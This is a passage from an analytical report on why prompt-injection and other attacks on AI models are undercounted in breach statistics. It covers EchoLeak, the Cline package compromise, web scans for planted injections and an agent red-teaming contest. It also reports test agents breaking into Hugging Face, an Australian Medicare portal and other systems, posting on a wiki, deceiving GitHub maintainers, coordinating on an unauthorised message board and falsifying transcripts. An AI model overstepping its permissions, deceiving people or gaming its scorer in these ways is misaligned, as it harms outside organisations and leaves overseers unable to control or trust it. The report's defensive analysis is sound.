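Other rules already cover some of these cases. ICLR's 2026 policy treats hidden instructions to AI models as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). A false claim on a CV is a matter for the employer, and a diverted payment is fraud whether or not a model was involved. Microsoft compares planted recommendations to adware and the manipulation of search results. One argument is that breach statistics should leave such cases out because they would do little to help a security team protect its data.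 Including them would also make it hard to define an attack. If any text that made a model rate a document more highly counted, a well-written abstract could qualify.

Others would call these cases losses of integrity caused by an attacker. Verizon already records a loss of integrity when a lie deceives a recruiter, so it would be odd to ignore the same lie when it deceives the recruiter's screening model. Other statistics may not include these cases either, because an employer that interviews a slightly weaker candidate has no obvious loss to report.

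Public registers of AI incidents take the broader view, though they count incidents differently. The AI Incident Database lists the 17 papers in the Nikkei Asia report as a single incident. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a machine-generated entry in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies Microsoft's finding as an incident partly because companies had made actual attempts. The entry carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. It mentions over 50 companies, whereas Microsoft counted about 50 prompts from 31 companies.

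The rule for what counts as an incident can affect the total more than anything attackers do. If Greenhouse's 1% held for all 300 million résumés it reviews in a year, about 3 million would contain hidden text. The table adds these to Verizon's 31,861 incidents. Because this combines a full year of résumés from one platform with a sample of cases from many contributors, it illustrates the effect of the rule but doesn't estimate hidden text's real share of incidents.

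| What counts as an incident | Résumés counted | Share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|
| Any hidden text | about 3 million | 99% |
| A hidden instruction, at hireEZ's proportions | up to about 300,000 | up to 90% |
| A hiring decision shown to have changed | unknown | unknown |

The last row is closest to how Verizon treats conventional attacks. Verizon doesn't count a phishing email that everyone ignores as an incident, because nobody can confirm a loss. Applying the same standard to attacks on models would exclude the millions of failed or harmless attempts. It would also exclude most of the successful ones, since the victim would have to prove that the text changed the decision.

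Which view prevails might therefore barely affect the published share, but it would affect the estimate of what that share misses. In the earlier invented example, 3,000 of 10,000 attacks were model-level, and the statistics correctly counted 60 of these along with 2,800 conventional ones. Suppose that half of the 3,000 only distorted a judgement, and that just 10 of the 60 counted cases were among these. Excluding them lowers the observed model-level share from 2.1% to 1.8%, while the true share falls from 30% to 18%. The counting rate rises from 2% to 3.3%, even though no more attacks have been detected.

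## How do victims learn that a model was involved, and must anyone report it?

Security staff at the fictional manufacturer that lost $40,000 might find the hidden text in the email. The AI assistant's provider might spot it while reviewing traffic, or an outside researcher might publish a warning that leads someone to check old messages. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have to work backwards from a visible consequence, in this case the supplier's complaint about an unpaid invoice.

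### EchoLeak and the vendor's assurance

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An attacker could email instructions that Copilot would later read and follow, sending private company data to the attacker without the victim clicking anything. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

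Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time it became public on June 11. The company told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites Microsoft's disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, while *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the company knew of no exploitation. The last claim is weaker because it would still be true if an attack had gone undetected.

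Microsoft may well be right that nobody used EchoLeak against a customer, but it relied on its own data, and an outsider can't repeat the search. On June 11, 2025, a customer with Copilot's default 180-day audit log could have looked back to mid-December 2024. But that log omits the text of conversations, so an attack could have looked like an employee's ordinary request.

EchoLeak has an entry in the CVE register because Microsoft had a product to fix. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Neither score depends on how often anyone used the flaw, and EchoLeak would have a single entry however many victims it had.

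### The Cline package

Cline is an AI coding assistant, and one version is available through npm, a public library of software packages. In December 2025, its developers set up an AI model to sort users' problem reports. Anyone could file a report, and the model could run commands, so a stranger could try to manipulate it through the text of a report.

The security researcher Adnan Khan warned Cline about this on January 1, 2026. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline did not act on the warning until Khan went public on February 9, 39 days later. The developers removed the sorting tool within 30 minutes, but while replacing their access keys, they deleted the wrong one and left an exposed key active. On February 17, somebody used that key to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed the open-source assistant OpenClaw on users' machines. The altered version stayed available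 for about eight hours.

The Cline attack was easy to notice because it ended as a conventional software attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Anyone comparing the altered package with the previous one could find the added instruction. It is harder to document how the model was manipulated. Rizwan explains how the manipulation could have exposed the key and credits Khan with identifying signs of compromise in Cline's release process, but he doesn't reproduce any text that an attacker gave the model.

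The public record also emphasises the conventional part of the attack. OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes how an unauthorised party used a compromised key to publish an altered package. Anyone classifying the incident from this entry would record a stolen credential and perhaps malware. Cline's users learned that a model was probably involved because Khan had already explained the weakness and Cline published its own account.

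Other consequences are too ordinary to prompt an investigation. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Nobody had attacked the assistant. The other customer might reasonably have assumed the class was full.

### How long discovery took in 2026

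Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their own agents had entered other organisations' computer systems. The companies were running the agents, mostly in training or tests, and the agents went beyond what their developers intended while working on their tasks. No outsider had manipulated the models, so these cases are not model-level exploitation as defined here, but they provide unusually good evidence about how long victims take to learn that a model was involved.

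Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, found an intrusion through its own monitoring and disclosed it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company did not know which model powered the agents, but suggested it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an openly available one without restrictions.

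Neither suggestion was right. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in an internal OpenAI test began breaking into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. An alert about unusual activity on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the intrusion the next day. The company announced its role on July 21. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), citing a talk OpenAI gave in August, adds that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some access credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

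Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that could have alerted it sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand the significance of this. Even the organisation that ran the model could notice odd behaviour without tracing an attack to it.

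OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23, and by the next day the company had identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no access.

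The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it could reach at first had not detected anything. One of the three victims was a security company whose automated scanner had run a harmful package that Claude had published. In this case, the evidence had existed all along and took about a day to find once somebody looked.

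The slowest notification whose exact dates are public concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Medicare's statistics portal on June 19, Australian time (June 18 UTC). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the government agency responsible on September 10, 83 days after the break-in.

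At most 54 of those days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the incident, and at least another 29 passed before the company told the victim. Better detection could have shortened the first period, but the second depended on what the company did with information it already had.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. In Information Age's earlier article, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The company found no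 evidence that it had accessed patient records.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When the victim learned whose model it was | Delay for the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 20 | By July 21 | Up to 10 days |
| Earliest Anthropic case | April | July 24 | July 27 or later | At least 88 days |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | 83 days |

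Outsiders revealed other cases. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective used public edit history to reconstruct about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had made on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI first publicly acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published. According to Fortune (2026), the wiki's moderators had begun deleting pages in June. This was months before the public learned where the pages came from.

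The UK's AI Security Institute found further incidents in its own tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, deceived people who maintain software there, and planted prompt injections. The Institute worked with GitHub to notify the users the models had dealt with. OpenAI has since said it will set up clearer procedures for notifying people about incidents in outside tests. Google may have had a similar case. A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, briefly mentions that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a security test in May.

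The table includes only incidents that somebody eventually discovered. An incident from April 2026 that is still unknown already has a longer delay than most of those listed, but it can't appear in the table, so the average delay for all incidents is probably longer than the table suggests.

### What a delay does to an annual count

A case can miss an annual statistic simply because the victim learns the cause too late. Suppose that attacks happen evenly through a year, that victims learn of a model's involvement after an average of D days, and that an unexplained attack is equally likely to come to light on any given day. The share of the year's attacks that victims have explained by December 31 is then:

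share explained by year-end = 1 − (D/365) × (1 − e^(−365/D))

With an average delay of 83 days, as in the Medicare case, victims would have explained 78% of the attacks by the end of the year. With an average of 365 days, the share would be 37%. If statisticians closed their count 150 days after the end of the year, these shares would rise to 96% and 58%.

The calculation assumes that every attack is eventually discovered, which is optimistic for attacks on customers' AI assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating their own agents, had the transcripts, and had a strong reason to search them after July. A provider whose customer has lost $40,000 to a false invoice may have kept no text to search and may never hear of the loss. OpenAI also notes in a report on malicious use that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, so even a diligent provider may see only part of it.

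### What the transcripts added

Hugging Face's analysts used its log of more than 17,000 events to work out a timeline and identify the credentials the agents had touched, but they could not tell from the log why the agents were there.

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models had broken in, initially explaining that they did so to obtain test solutions. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined about 1,300 transcripts. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked. About 700 agents had taken part in the attack, coordinating through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

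This was far better evidence than most victims could obtain, but it was still incomplete. The investigators were missing data on a small fraction of the relevant activity. Agents had also made small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

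OpenAI also chose which dates the investigators would cover and could redact non-public information from their report. Fortune points out that the review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR's team acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

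The Decoder reports that METR has since called for deeper access, so that investigators can read complete transcripts, interview staff and rerun the models involved. Such an investigation might be worthwhile after a break-in by hundreds of agents, but providers are unlikely to offer one to a manufacturer that has paid a false invoice.

### Which reporting laws could apply

Reporting laws are unlikely to cover the accounts-payable case. The table lists five of the main reporting duties and what triggers each one. The last column is an interpretation based on the facts of the fictional case.

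| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports, and how soon | Would the $40,000 payment count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | The organisation in charge of the data, within 72 hours of becoming aware where feasible | Probably not |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | A listed company, within four business days of deciding that it is material | Almost certainly not |
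| EU AI Act | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to property | The provider of a high-risk AI system, usually within 15 days | No |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | A critical safety incident | The developer of a frontier model, usually within 15 days | No |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | A substantial cyber incident | A covered operator, within 72 hours | Very unlikely |

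Under the GDPR, a personal-data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The false invoice gave the company a thief's bank details, but didn't necessarily expose or alter anyone's personal data. If the hidden text had made the assistant email a list of suppliers' contacts to a stranger, the manufacturer might have had to notify the data protection authority, and also the people on the list if the risk to them was high.

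Even so, the 72 hours would begin only when the manufacturer became aware of the breach. It would then have to report what happened to the data and the likely consequences, but the GDPR does not specifically require it to state whether anyone had manipulated a model. The company could therefore accurately report the leak as an email sent to the wrong person, if that was all it knew. The GDPR could also help companies discover breaches, because a service provider that processes personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay.

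The securities rules use a less precise financial threshold. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a listed manufacturer could lose $40,000 without its investors caring. But the rules treat a series of related events as one incident. If the same hidden text had diverted hundreds of payments, the combined loss might be material, but only if somebody had connected the payments. The company would then have to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, but not technical details that would hinder its response.

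The EU AI Act comes closer because it defines a serious incident as one involving an AI system. The definition covers deaths, serious damage to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringements of certain fundamental rights. A large diverted payment might count as serious harm to property. But the duty to report falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the accounts-payable assistant probably isn't high-risk. The EU has also postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems.

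A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. Neither the manufacturer nor the firm that built its assistant would normally have to report under these rules. The model's developer might, but the rules are about systemic risk, and a $40,000 loss is small by that standard.

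California's law also applies to developers. OpenAI (2026) lists it, along with the EU's code, among the requirements its governance framework addresses. The law's critical safety incidents include death or bodily injury that results from someone gaining access to a model's weights or a developer losing control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can also qualify if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A misleading summary of one invoice is far less serious than any of these.

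US critical-infrastructure reporting depends on a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had postponed its target date to May 2026. The timing makes little difference to this case because, although some manufacturers count as critical infrastructure, one diverted payment is not the substantial disruption the law is meant to cover. The case for reporting would be much stronger if an assistant altered settings in a factory's control system.

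The manufacturer might still report the theft to its bank, its insurer and the police, and other laws or contracts could require it to.

Even an actual intrusion can fall outside the regulatory rules, at least in the view of the officials who handled the Medicare incident. In their briefing for the minister, they described the breach as low impact and said it had no regulatory implications. They had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or credentials.

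The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the EU's code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that thousands of agents' posts on a wiki don't fit neatly into either category. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

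### What voluntary registers add

Voluntary registers can record incidents that no law requires anyone to report. The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm or near-harm involving AI, largely from public reports, and accepts submissions from anyone. Readers can find an incident filed under the AI system involved, even if a breach report might classify the same incident as phishing or fraud.

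The OECD's monitor draws on news coverage. The machine-generated explanation in the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) treats an event as an incident because the harm had occurred and the AI system's role was pivotal. The $40,000 payment would have a good chance of meeting both conditions, because the money is gone and the employee relied on the assistant's claim that the bank details had been verified. But the monitor would need a news article about the case, and a journalist is unlikely to write about a false invoice unless somebody has already found the hidden text.

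The monitor's entries also depend on how much its sources explain. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) combines the breaches at three organisations in one entry, so counting entries would understate the number of victims. The machine-generated text attributes the breaches to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments, which is a reasonable summary of Anthropic's account.

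MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, offers a more private alternative. Its AI Incident Sharing initiative, launched in 2024, lets organisations share anonymised incident reports with a trusted group. This could capture attacks that a company would never announce, including some that caused no reportable loss. But a company still has to recognise an attack before it can submit it. Anonymity can also make it hard to tell whether two registers describe the same event, which makes it harder to estimate the number of uncounted attacks by comparing lists.

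### Reasons to stay silent

A company may have good reasons to delay disclosure. Announcing EchoLeak between January and June 2025, before Microsoft had finished its fix, could have helped attackers. Anthropic initially withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had entered. But delay can also leave a flaw unfixed. Cline's developers ignored a private warning for 39 days, then removed the vulnerable tool within half an hour of Khan's public warning.

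Companies may also avoid disclosing incidents to protect their reputations. Disclosure embarrasses whoever bought the assistant, and the provider might lose customers or be sued. If only one company discloses its incidents, it can also look less safe than competitors that have never searched for theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic found many of their 2026 cases in retrospective reviews, so a company with no published incidents may not have done such a review.

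Victims can also want to keep a breach quiet. In the Medicare case, a member of the minister's staff noticed news coverage of OpenAI's new disclosure targets, which were six business days for incidents ready to publish and twelve for those needing a minor investigation. The agency's security chief then texted someone in the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to make anything public unless both sides agreed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, and twelve business days from that date would have ended on August 28, before the company announced the targets. The public learned of the breach on September 24.

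## What do researchers find when they look for attacks directly?

Researchers can search for the text that attackers plant, rather than wait for a victim or an AI company to report an attack. The public web is the easiest place to search, because anyone can download its pages and no company has to open its records.

### Counting planted text on the web

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as tutorials that quoted an injection to explain it. After checking the matches, some of them in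 groups, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

That is about 8 pages in a million, or one host in 87,000. The page figure happens to be close to the invented ten attacks in a million requests used earlier, but it measures pages rather than requests, so a page that nobody opens counts as much as a popular one. The 10,000 most popular sites had lower rates than the rest.

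The site's own operator had added the text in 81% of cases, while comments and other user posts accounted for under 2%. The purposes of the injections, shown in the next table, help to explain this. The table covers 15,387 injections, because Khodayari and colleagues added some they found through Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet servers. One injection can have several purposes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

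| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 10% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

The researchers class disruption, promotion and data theft as offensive. By that definition, between 58% and 68% of the injections are malicious, depending on how much the categories overlap. But a site owner who tells visiting AI systems to return random numbers may only want to spoil the data of a company that copies the site without permission. Counting only attempts to steal data or run destructive commands (another 157 cases) would put the malicious share at about 1%.

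Google also scanned several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, used the company's Gemini model to check whether each passage fit the page's subject, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were educational material. The actual injections were mainly pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. The researchers also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several pages containing instructions for assistants to delete the user's files. They thought most of the people who wrote the injections were experimenting or joking.

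Google reports that the malicious category of injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it doesn't say how many injections it found or what share were malicious. Chance could easily explain a rise from 25 pages to 33, but it would be a much less likely explanation for a rise from 2,500 to 3,300. A single operator could still have caused the larger rise by adding the same text to hundreds of pages.

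*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, is by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team searched the company's own monitoring data and describes thirteen cases. In one, a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. In another, two websites contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Of all the attacks Unit 42 detected, 28.6% were meant only to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data, and 9.5% to get past AI content moderation. Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of detections or the number of pages it searched, so readers can't work out how common these attacks are.

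| Search | Pages searched | How the researchers looked | Injections found | Judged malicious | Confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion, plus two server indexes | Phrases, then checks by researchers | 15,387 | About 1% to 68%, depending on the definition | None; they did not look for victims |
| Google | 2 to 3 billion a month | Phrases, then Gemini, then human review | No total given | No share given | None reported |
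| Unit 42 | Own monitoring data, size not given | The company's own detection | 13 cases described, no total given | No overall share given | None known for the advert attack |

Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes a smaller search, which started from four trigger phrases and verified ten cases on live sites. These included attempts to commit financial fraud and to steal the keys to online services.

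Researchers disagree about basic features of these attacks. Unit 42 found that 38% of the injections it collected were in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues found that at least 87% of theirs were invisible to a human visitor. The two teams probably collected different kinds of text. Unit 42 and Google also judge severity differently. Unit 42 grades an injection by what its author wanted, so it rates an instruction to delete a database as critical. Google considered similar instructions unlikely to work.

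Khodayari and colleagues' final criterion was whether a passage functions as an instruction to an automated system. Researchers' own writing can meet this criterion. Unit 42's article, for example, opens with a note asking AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the article.

### How often the planted text works

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections by giving the pages to 13 models in four formats, from plain text to the server's raw response, and asking for a summary each time. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800 runs, while small models reading plain text did so 8% of the time. Some of the rates are low more because runs failed than because models resisted the instruction. With raw responses, 26% of the runs ended in an error because the page was too long for the model.

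As a rough estimate, if 8 pages in a million contain an injection and a commercial model follows 0.6% of them, an agent reading random pages would follow roughly one injection per 20 million pages. Most of the injections it followed would be nonsense or self-promotion. But real agents don't read random pages. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates of injections, even among some of the more popular sites, so an agent that screens applicants or buys goods would encounter more injections than the average suggests.

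A web scan also counts whatever text is online on the day, whereas Verizon counts breaches within a year. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their pages in the Internet Archive and found that, of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. Comparing the 12,075 injections with a year's breaches would therefore treat old text, and text that no assistant followed, as equivalent to new attacks that caused confirmed harm.

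### Decoy services

Researchers can also look for attacks by running a decoy AI service, a fake assistant put online to record what strangers do to it. Because the decoy has no legitimate users, almost every request is worth reading, and researchers largely avoid the false alarms that overwhelm a detector on a busy service.

A decoy would mainly attract people who scan the internet for exposed AI services, and some who are just curious. It would miss a thief who emails a false invoice to one manufacturer, unless it had a convincing mailbox that the thief chose to target. It can't show harm, because it has no money or real data to lose. The number of attacks on a decoy depends on how easy it is to find, so ten times as many recorded attempts wouldn't mean ten times as many attacks on real companies.

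Some website owners already set traps for AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections on 18 hosts that told visiting agents to contact an outside address or do something else that would reveal them. The total number of prompt injections includes these, even though they record AI visitors rather than people attacking AI systems.

### What the agent competition measured

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, describes a public competition that produced far higher success rates for some models than the web scan did. About 3% of the 272,000 attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in 34 of the 41 scenarios an automated judge also scored whether the agent's reply hid the attack from the user. The other seven scenarios checked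 only the action, so some successes may not have been hidden.

The results suggest how often a user might notice an attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply. Claude Opus 4.5 took the action far less often, and only about 24% of those cases passed. Even with prize money for concealment, roughly half or more of the harmful actions on each model failed the check, though a busy user could still overlook the signs.

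The researchers call their results an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Contestants could read the agent's conversation, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could retry as often as they liked for a share of $40,000. A criminal emailing a stranger's assistant usually has none of these advantages.

The rate per attempt can also understate what a prepared criminal could do, because it includes failed experiments. The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model, and these worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 but 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an openly available model. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A group that sends 10,000 clumsy injections that work 0.5% of the time would succeed 50 times, as would a group that sends 100 tested ones that work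 half the time. A contest doesn't measure how many criminals of either kind exist, and that number matters most for a breach statistic.

### The 340% and 72-hour claims

Two figures recur in writing about prompt injection: that attempts rose by 340% in a year, and that two-thirds of successful attacks went undetected for more than 72 hours. In a blog post for the software vendor Waxell, Logan Kelly attributes both to an April 2026 report by the Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit. Kelly says the report drew on "industry threat intelligence from Q4 2025".

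The nonprofit Center for Internet Security is more cautious in its own report, *Prompt Injections* (2026), dated March 18, which calls such attacks "likely an increasing threat" to US state and local governments. The report bases this on the spread of generative AI, the technology's susceptibility, and attackers' intent to target it. *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, a Help Net Security article about the report, cites a survey of 51 state and territorial technology chiefs. In 2025, 82% said their employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. More use gives attackers more opportunities, but these figures don't measure how many attacks occurred.

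Other publications attribute the 340% figure differently. ThreatCluster's *OrcaRouter AI Threat Report 2026 Highlights Rising Prompt Injection Risks* credits it to a company called OrcaRouter, and Astra Bastion's *State of AI Security 2026* presents it as a finding from its own analysis of more than 10,000 incidents. An unnamed common source seems more likely than three organisations independently arriving at exactly 340%.

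Even a genuine count could overstate the growth in attacks. A 340% rise means 4.4 times as many recorded attempts. If twice as many companies monitored their AI systems, and their detectors caught twice the share of attacks, recorded attempts would quadruple even if attackers changed nothing. A 10% rise in real attempts would account for the rest. Google's 32% rise over three months would compound to about 200% over a year if it continued, but that figure covers planted text on web pages, and the starting amount is unknown.

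The 72-hour figure requires even better data, because calculating it takes a set of attacks known to have succeeded, with a start date and a discovery date for each. It necessarily excludes attacks that nobody has discovered. Taken at face value, the figure is less alarming than it sounds. If two-thirds of attacks last longer than three days, and an undiscovered attack is equally likely to be discovered on any given day, the average delay is only about 7.4 days. Logs kept for 30 days would then still exist for 98% of the discovered attacks. The delays in the Medicare and Anthropic cases were more than ten times the average delay.

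"Industry threat intelligence" doesn't identify a data set, a definition of an attempt, or the count for either year. Unless somebody publishes those details, neither figure should be used to estimate how much exploitation goes uncounted.

Broader claims need the same care. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) covers a report from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. One of the article's examples is a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database with no attacker involved. According to the article, an attacker could exploit the same excessive permissions. That is reasonable, but the deletion was an accident and isn't evidence of an attack.

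### The sceptical case

A sceptic could argue from these findings that breach statistics include few model-level exploits because few occur. Khodayari and colleagues searched more than a billion pages and two server indexes and found 13 attempts to steal data. Google did not see significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025, although anyone could have copied them. A few recurring templates account for most of the planted text, and the best commercial models usually ignore it.

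Proven losses are also scarce. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which the advert attack worked against a system in actual use. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak. Barracuda gave examples of invoice emails with hidden instructions but did not name any company that had paid. Many of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026 involved no outside attacker.

Criminals also have little need for a new method. Stolen credentials were the way in for 13% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, and attackers still get in through unpatched software. A thief who can log in as an employee knows what to expect, while an injection that works today may fail when the provider updates the model. Google says that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that in the past even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. It expects this to change as AI systems become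 more capable.

Sceptics can also point out that many of the companies publishing alarming figures sell protection against these attacks. They can add that some people who believe in a large hidden problem have made their claim untestable, because they conclude that attacks are common if a search finds any and well hidden if it finds none.

### What the searches could have missed

A search that finds few attacks is evidence that attacks are rare only to the extent that it would have found more if they were common. Suppose, for illustration, that a web scan would find few serious attacks 90% of the time if they were rare, and 60% of the time if they were common but mostly in private email. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then lower the chance that attacks are common from 50% to 40%. If the scan also covered private email and still found few attacks, it would justify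 a much larger drop.

These scans found no more than a handful of serious attempts, which is strong evidence for the sceptic's view that criminals are not using public web pages to attack AI assistants on a large scale. The scans may have missed some attacks, because a site can show the planted text only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to the archive's crawler. They also left out most social media, pages behind a login, and text inside images.

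The search phrases are another limitation. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found directly order the model to abandon its task, but they found most of these by searching for such orders. They describe the result as a lower bound and say the method may miss implicit, disguised and non-English text. For example, the fictional invoice email's instruction to report that new bank details have been verified might not contain any of the 3,963 search phrases.

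That email would also never have appeared in Common Crawl. An attack placed on a web page works only if a suitable agent visits, but an attacker can send an email directly to a company whose assistant may be able to read its files or influence its payments. Someone planning to steal money therefore has good reason to prefer email, and the crude text on public pages may tell us little about such attackers.

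The shortage of proven losses is weaker evidence than it looks that attacks are rare, because the same shortage would appear if few attacks were counted. But it doesn't show that a large share of attacks is hidden either, and anyone who believes this should be able to name a result that would change their mind.

An audit of fraud cases that companies have already closed could produce one such result. In the earlier invented example, where 30% of attacks were model-level, 180 of the 2,980 cases recorded under conventional headings (6%) were really attacks on a model. If auditors drew 300 of the 2,980 at random and examined the original emails, documents and AI records, they should find about 18. If the decisive text survived in only half of the cases, they should still find about nine, and the chance of finding none would be around 1 in 9,000. Finding none would therefore rule out that example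 almost completely. Auditors could easily identify the fictional $40,000 payment as an attack on a model if the email were still in the inbox.

The audit would cover only losses that somebody noticed. Researchers could look for unnoticed ones by searching complete records at companies whose agents read outside email and can move money or data. If they caught most of the test attacks a colleague had secretly planted, including subtle ones, but found hardly any real attacks, it would be hard to keep believing in a large hidden share at companies like those.

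## Can overlapping reports and surveys reveal the uncounted attacks?

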